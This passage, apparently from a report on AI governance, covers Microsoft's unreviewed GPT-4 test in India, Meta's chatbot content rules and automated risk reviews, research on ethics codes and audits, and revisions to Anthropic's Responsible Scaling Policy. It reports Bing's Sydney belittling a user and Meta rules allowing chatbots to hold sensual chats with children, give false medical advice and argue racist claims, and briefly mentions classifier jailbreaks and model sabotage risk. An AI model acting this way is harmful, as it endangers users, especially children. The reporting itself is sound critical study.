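In Microsoft's defence, it had released the chatbot in stages to find such problems before most people had access, and this partly worked. But OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the early model could give inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

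On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, Microsoft received another warning when a user in India complained on its support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but it closely resembles the later ones. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of Bing Chat and said that it had been testing a chat feature in India, based on earlier models, since late 2020. Microsoft didn't fix the problem before the launch.

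### The test in India and the joint safety board

The trial in India also raised the more serious question of whether Microsoft had permission to run it. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI had set up the review process for a joint Deployment Safety Board. The companies agreed that a model that reached certain levels of ability would need the board's review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies documented the model's risks, tests and safeguards for the board. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product.

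In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed this board, in a story that the NZ Herald republished. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Bing test in India in 2022 had used GPT-4, months before the model's public release, and he had heard that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

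A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

Microsoft later withdrew the central part of that denial. After the New Yorker repeated the claim in an April 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

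The matter came up in court the next month, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she thought companies needed to get into the habit of following their safety processes before models became more powerful. In the same case, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, described a separate attempt to get a model past the board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

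Microsoft very likely let the public use GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and he and Campbell had both left OpenAI critical of the company. But Microsoft has now confirmed the part of his account that it once denied, and Campbell testified in court about the missing evaluation.

The board's rules were reasonable and required a review at the right time, but the board had no way to keep the model from users until it had finished that review. Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on in its own search engine, and the board apparently found out only from complaints. The board didn't object afterwards, so it also missed its chance to show that skipping a review would have consequences.

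Soon after the Bing launch, Microsoft cut another source of internal criticism, its ethics and society team. The team, which was separate from the Office of Responsible AI, helped designers apply the company's principles to their products. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and that the company's layoffs in early 2023 eliminated it. At the time of the reorganisation, an executive told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

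Microsoft replied that it had expanded the Office of Responsible AI and the number of people doing responsible-AI work in product teams. The later growth in its case numbers is consistent with that. Still, while launching its most unpredictable product, it cut specialists whose job was to raise problems during design. A later section covers interviews with ethics staff at other companies, which help show how much such specialists can achieve without formal power.

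### What Meta's reviewers approved for chatbots

Reviewers can approve a bad rule even when they see it in time. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

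Meta's rules let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules did prohibit descriptions of sexual acts with a child during role play. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

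Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions about it in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesperson called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited content that sexualises children. Meta did not comment on the passage about race, according to PC Gamer.

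Meta's explanation implies that its reviewers either overlooked the passages in a very long document, in which case their approval meant little, or read them and judged them acceptable, which would be worse. Either way, Meta had the people one would want in such a review, including a senior ethicist, and still approved rules it would not defend in public.

Part of the trouble may be that the reviewers had to decide where to draw the line between what a chatbot could and couldn't say. The document defined acceptable answers, and noted that these weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A reviewer who works through hundreds of such examples can end up debating the wording of a romantic conversation with a 13-year-old and miss the more important question of whether a chatbot should have romantic conversations with children at all.

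In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between a social network that lets a user post something offensive and a company whose own chatbot writes it. Meta had years of experience in deciding which users' posts to leave up. If it used the same standard for its chatbots, it used the wrong one, because it should have judged their output by what it was willing to say itself.

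### Investigations and lawsuits after the Reuters report

Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about its chatbots in 2023, complained in a new letter that the company had changed the rules only because of Reuters, which he called evidence of a disregard for child safety (Markey, 2025). Forty-four state and territorial attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies that they would use their powers to protect children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children.

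In late August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It announced parental controls in October. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters (chatbots with invented personalities) until it had a new version ready.

Court documents suggest that some of Meta's staff had asked for such protections much earlier. New Mexico's attorney general had sued the company over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters reported in January 2026 that internal messages in the case showed safety staff objecting to romantic chatbots in early 2024. According to one message, staff had pushed for controls that let parents switch the chatbots off, but managers had refused because of a decision by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said the state had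 picked out documents to give a misleading picture. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, though the case was mainly about the social networks.

If the messages are accurate, some Meta staff had asked the right question more than a year before Reuters did. They could recommend parental controls but couldn't delay the chatbots until the controls existed. Meta added the protections only after its rules became public.

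### Meta's plan to automate its risk reviews

By the time of the Reuters report, Meta was already changing how it reviewed products. For years, human risk assessors had to approve a new feature before it could go out to users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that internal documents from 2025 described a system in which AI would handle up to 90 per cent of all risk assessments.

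Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from the AI. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them, and the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launching. People still review some projects, for example if the risks are new or the team wants more advice. But human review is no longer automatic, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

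The table compares the process with Meta's old one and with Microsoft's.

| Step | Microsoft | Meta before 2025 | Meta's new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Teams releasing generative AI or planning a sensitive use | Teams launching new features or updates | The same teams, through a questionnaire |
| Who reviews | Assessors, plus the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses | Human risk assessors | AI in up to 90 per cent of cases |
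| What the review can require | Tests, safeguards, limits on use, a staged release | Changes before approval | Requirements that the product team confirms it has met |
| Who has the final say | Senior executives in hard cases | Risk assessors, for ordinary launches | Usually the product team |

Meta's main argument for the change is speed. Its chief privacy officer for product, Michel Protti, told staff that it would simplify decisions and give product teams more responsibility. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it would audit the AI's decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that Meta also pointed to the more than $8 billion it had invested in its privacy programme.

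The case for automation has some merit. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, said that people can only review so much, and that automation could cut duplicated work if people check the results. Consistent rules may also be fairer than a process whose outcome depends on the assessor. And if assessors spend less time on trivial updates, they could have more time for dangerous ones.

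Former employees doubted the plan would work that way. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches so often finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

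The documents also cast doubt on Meta's assurance about low-risk decisions, because they show that the company was considering automated reviews for youth risk, AI safety, violent content and falsehoods. In these areas, a change that looks routine can do serious damage. A product team that doesn't see a risk won't mention it in a questionnaire, and the team has little reason to request a human review that could delay its launch.

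Microsoft's questionnaire has the same weakness, since its software also relies on what the product team reports. But Microsoft uses the answers to decide which requirements a product faces, and assessors still check the results, whereas at Meta the answers can lead to a decision with no human involved. Meta's audits may catch mistakes, but they happen after launch, too late to prevent harm to the first users.

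Meta has gone ahead with the change. In October 2025 it told employees in its risk organisation that it would cut jobs there, because automation had reduced the need for manual reviews. Protti said the new process was more consistent and more accurate. Meta did not publish audit results that would let outsiders check this claim.

The law has slowed the change in places. Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, so the company can automate that review but can't drop it. The requirement doesn't cover the other questions, such as whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers. An internal announcement said that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, where platforms have wider legal duties to protect their users.

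## What studies find about ethics codes, ethics teams and outside audits

Most of the known decisions at Google, Microsoft and Meta became public because the company reported them or because something went wrong. Researchers have tried to find out more systematically whether ethics codes and reviews change what companies do. A principle prevents harm only if someone notices a problem, the company changes the product, and the change makes the product less harmful. Most studies cover only one of these steps.

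### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code influences such decisions. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer.

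The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and told them it was the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Seven scenarios came from dilemmas that developers had discussed on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

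The code made no statistically significant difference on any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars reduced their pollution only when they detected an official test. Among the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. On the diesel scenario, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the code's effect runs from 13 percentage points fewer professionals writing the software to 24 points more. On some other scenarios, nearly everyone gave the same answer, which left little room for the code to help. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a detailed code to that general statement. McNamara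 and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would provide little evidence about a code that a company enforces. Participants faced no consequences for their answers, and no reviewer could reject their choices. In a company, a code can work without changing anyone's mind, because a reviewer can use it to block a launch and a developer can cite it when refusing an order. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to their managers, so they evidently didn't need a code to know that something was wrong. The experiment is better evidence against the idea that companies can improve decisions just by publishing principles and asking staff to read them.

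Knowing about a real scandal may have more effect. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software, while the other students were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers didn't control who knew about the scandal, though, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

Developers now write ethical instructions for AI systems as well as for people. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao (2026) studied 40,079 files that tell AI coding agents how to behave and found ethics-related statements in 39.4 per cent of them. Most of these statements concerned accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability. They mainly served the interests of people working on the software, whereas public ethics codes aim to protect users and society. Gao notes that nobody has tested whether the agents follow these instructions,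 so we don't yet have even the kind of evidence about agents that McNamara and colleagues collected about people.

### Why ethics staff struggle to change products

Two studies are based on interviews with people whose job is to apply the principles inside companies. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies.

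Launch dates were a recurring obstacle to ethics work. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often brought in ethics staff only after their team had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the release. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Sam said nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time because they had to launch. A former engineer said sometimes no vice-president would support ethics staff who got in the way of a colleague's launch. A director at a company that academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

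Companies also judged product teams by numbers such as clicks, monthly users and revenue, which don't measure prevented harms. One intern's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing the spread of harmful material. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some couldn't get credit for it in performance reviews. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

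Without formal authority, ethics staff relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. One intern had three managers in three months. The reorganisation that shrank Microsoft's ethics and society team is a more extreme example. Speaking up was also risky. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it.

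Interviewees in both studies reported better results when they joined a project at the idea stage, because the team could still change direction easily. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted leaders to make early reviews compulsory, fund them and let ethics staff require changes before launch. Rakova and colleagues found a few organisations that already had regular reviews and clear ways to take a problem to senior managers. They also held a workshop where several groups called for a veto that business considerations couldn't override.

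Some ethics staff had more success when they avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This approach is sensible when a system works badly for some users, since fixing it improves the product. It is less useful when the right decision is to drop a feature that works as intended.

These accounts are a better guide to the obstacles than to how often companies ignore good advice. Both teams found some of their interviewees through other interviewees, and Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements. Product managers' views are mostly missing, and some of the advice they rejected may have been poor. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure would include an auditor with only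 one such recommendation, so it doesn't measure how much of the advice companies rejected.

More recent research suggests the problem persists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, reports that nearly all the papers it covers mention weak organisational support. Many describe resistance from leaders when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. The review includes the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, but it shows that many other researchers have heard the same complaints.

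*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four AI organisations and reaches a similar conclusion. All four had public commitments, governance frameworks and ethics initiatives, but the people responsible for ethics lacked the authority to change major decisions under competitive pressure. Four cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to companies that have no ethics programme or openly reject having one.

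### When funding waits for the review

Stanford University gave its reviewers a way to delay projects, which most of the interviewees lacked. Its Ethics and Society Review covers AI research proposals submitted for funding to a large institute at the university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that, in the first year, the institute released no grant until the applicants had completed the review.

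Applicants wrote a short statement about the risks their work posed to society and how they would reduce them. After the institute picked the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and sent comments. If the reviewers had concerns, the applicants had to reply, and the exchange could take several rounds. The panel then made a recommendation, but the institute kept the final decision.

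In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned, though identifying a risk doesn't ensure that it gets addressed.

The evidence that projects changed comes from the researchers themselves. Of the 23 who answered a survey, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 77 per cent, according to Stanford University). In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change. One team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher couldn't change the data the panel commented on because it had already been collected. Company ethics staff face the same problem when they see a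 product too late.

Some of the changes were modest. One team was developing a way to detect stress at work, and the panel worried that employers or governments could use it for surveillance. The team eventually promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper about the project, and the panel accepted this. Such a promise may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from misusing the technology.

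Bernstein and colleagues note that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes or behaviour before the review. A few people applied for the grant because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so the participants may have been unusually receptive. The panel never recommended refusing a grant, although at least one member had wanted to veto several projects. We therefore can't tell from the results what would have happened if the panel had tried to stop a project that the institute badly wanted to fund.

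Making the review compulsory still matters, because it reaches researchers who wouldn't have volunteered. Among the surveyed researchers whose proposals passed without a further exchange, 37 per cent said they would go through the review again only if they had to. By November 2024 the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a submission by Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. The submission lists risks that came up, such as bias in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, but doesn't report whether the finished research caused less harm.

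A company could copy the basic idea by refusing to release a model until its reviewers had finished. That rule would be harder to keep, because a delayed grant does a university little harm, while a delayed product can lose customers to a rival. A company may also have far more cases to review. Microsoft's process handles more generative AI cases in an average week than the Stanford panel handled in its first year. Bernstein and colleagues expected that even 100 proposals would require changes to Stanford's process, perhaps with junior staff filtering out the low-risk ones.

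### What happened after a public audit named companies

Outside auditors can't delay a launch, but they can test a product after release and publish the results. In May 2017, researchers tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, balanced by gender and skin tone. All three systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on the group they handled best.

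The auditors sent each company its results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). In the table, the gap is the difference between each system's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
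|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions of their systems within seven months of receiving the results. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

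Amazon and Kairos don't work as a control group because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had some influence on it. The evidence from the three named companies is stronger because they improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted, and both Microsoft and IBM referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The audit very probably sped up their work, though we can't say by how much.

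The lower error rates are also limited to guessing gender, and a company can get better at that without getting better at identifying people. A 2019 US government study of 189 facial recognition algorithms found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two Asian or African-American faces than two white ones. Companies may also have tuned their systems to the kind of photographs in the audit. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent.

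Fixing one harm can cause another. IBM responded to the criticism by building a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who hadn't agreed to this use. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) discuss five ethical concerns about audits of facial recognition and warn that auditors can add to the harms they are trying to expose.

Public audits also have trouble keeping up with changing products. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier outside audits of the video platform. The earlier papers left out important details, such as how long the automated test accounts should watch a video. Changes to TikTok's web pages often broke the auditors' software. The videos also change so quickly that even audits begun a few days apart may disagree.

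The facial analysis companies worked in a slower market. IBM took 66 days to release its update, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. A company that releases a new AI model every seven weeks would release three or four in 190 days. Its customers might have moved to a newer model before it fixed the one the auditors had tested, and the auditors would have to test the newer model to find out whether it had the same problem.

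### Why it is hard to tell whether a review works

The public often doesn't hear about successful reviews. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes this point about audits before launch, since a company that finds a problem early can fix it before anyone outside knows. News reports therefore overrepresent failures, while companies' own reports overrepresent successes. We can't combine the two to estimate how often reviews work, because we don't know how many cases are missing from either.

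Comparing reviewed products with unreviewed ones doesn't reliably show whether reviews reduce harm. If reviews are voluntary, careful teams are more likely to ask for one, and their products might have been safer anyway. If a company sends its riskiest products to reviewers, those products may cause more harm than the rest even when the reviewers do a good job. A compulsory review, like Stanford's, prevents teams from choosing whether to be reviewed, but leaves no unreviewed projects for comparison.

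A company could get much better evidence from its own review process than any of these studies had access to. It could ask each product team to record its plans before the review, so that outsiders could later see what changed. It could also randomly assign some borderline products to a full or a lighter review, then have independent testers look for harm in both groups. A company like Microsoft, with thousands of cases a year, has enough products for such a trial.

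Without such trials, the evidence is stronger for some steps between principle and outcome than for others. Researchers have run an experiment on whether reading a code changes decisions, and have done many interviews about why companies don't act on warnings. The best evidence on whether reviews change projects is what a few dozen Stanford researchers said about their own work. The audit of facial analysis systems measured the products themselves, but not what happened to the people whose faces they analysed.

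In one case described in *Can AI be Auditable?*, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gave outside auditors data about an algorithm it used. The auditors found that the algorithm's effects were discriminatory, and the affected students then obtained redress. The auditors could show the discrimination because they had the agency's records, but by then the system had already harmed people. There is no comparable evidence that an internal review at an AI company prevented harm before a launch.

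## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the removal of its pause promise

Most of the ethics staff in the interview studies could not delay a launch. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to delay its models if its safeguards weren't ready. The promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

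### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 set stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. It hoped to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

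Anthropic had to test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more hardware. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the next threshold. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to put the next level's safeguards in place, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

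The policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in response to reckless rivals, an exception that Williams and Freund call an "escape clause" in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could use it only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover a situation that could easily arise in ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another company had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

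The testing schedule also proved hard to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.
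- It hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. The missing techniques do matter, though the three days hardly do. Anthropic blamed the three-month schedule for rushed work and extended it to six months, accepting older results in the hope of getting better ones. METR's long-run estimate at the time was that time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, they would grow about 1.8-fold between tests instead of 1.3-fold.

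### The ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that it had. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. ASL-3 also required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

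Here the policy worked as Anthropic intended. Anthropic had the safeguards ready at launch and didn't wait for proof that the model was dangerous. It says the need to comply led it to develop better classifiers, at a reasonable cost to the company. The company might have built them anyway, but the policy made them a condition of the launch.

Eight days before that launch, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Previously, the only insiders excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues in its changelog that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users who got round the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible,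 but Anthropic changed the standard so soon before having to meet it that outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old one.

The policy also influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and others followed. California, New York and the European Union have since required such frameworks by law, and Anthropic complies through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

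### Nine versions and the models released under them

Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. The table lists each version with the main models Anthropic released under it.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Main models released under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | First version | Claude 3 (Mar 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) |
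| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | Tests every six months; new threshold for AI research | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025) |
| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | More thresholds that call for safeguards beyond ASL-3 | None |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) to Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 2026) |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | Complete rewrite; pause promise removed | None |
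| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | Mythos Preview (restricted) and Opus 4.7 (Apr 2026) |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Fable 5 (Jun 2026) |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | Research threshold revised again; new rules for risk reports | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 (Nov 2026) |

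Anthropic kept the first version of the policy for almost thirteen months, but issued all five 2026 versions within nineteen weeks. Some changes strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes weakened oversight, such as version 3.4's requirement that Anthropic show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to show them to all staff with regular clearance.

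### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, and expects them to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ much more for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommends that a company with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading governments couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require Security Level 4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, complete records of its AI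 development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. It promises to do this work but does not guarantee that the model will be safe enough as a result.

Many of these plans are in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as binding. One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", or ways round the classifiers, that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal is much easier to check than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", though Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and judged the result.

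Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of how that model affects the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

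Anthropic must get external review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automating research) and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

The policy still contains promises to delay a highly capable model, but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
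- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

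Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. Five days after that version took effect, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Version 3.1 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic didn't consider Mythos Preview one of these, so the policy allowed the company to withhold the model but did not require it.

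### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument for removing the promise was that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while less careful rivals carried on. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable national intelligence agencies, as "currently not possible".

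Another reason was that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

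The wet-lab trial is a clear example of testing that couldn't keep up with releases. But uncertainty about a model's safety doesn't by itself justify dropping the pause promise. In May 2025, Anthropic responded to such uncertainty by adding ASL-3 safeguards to a model it couldn't show was safe. It could do this because those safeguards were practical to implement. If nobody knows how to build the next level of safeguards, the same caution would mean stopping work, and Anthropic was not willing to do that while its competitors continued.

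Holden Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0, defended the change in a post. According to Williams and Freund, the case for the new version also included an argument about incentives. The old policy required Anthropic to provide very expensive safeguards, or even pause, if it declared that a model had reached a high threshold, so the company had a reason to conclude that the dangerous ability was absent.

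One decision from that month shows how this could happen. Version 2.2 had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

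None of this proves that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6. But the decision depended heavily on the judgement of people whose employer would have faced extra obligations if they had decided otherwise. The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that it has reached a threshold, but it also requires less of the company when it does.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

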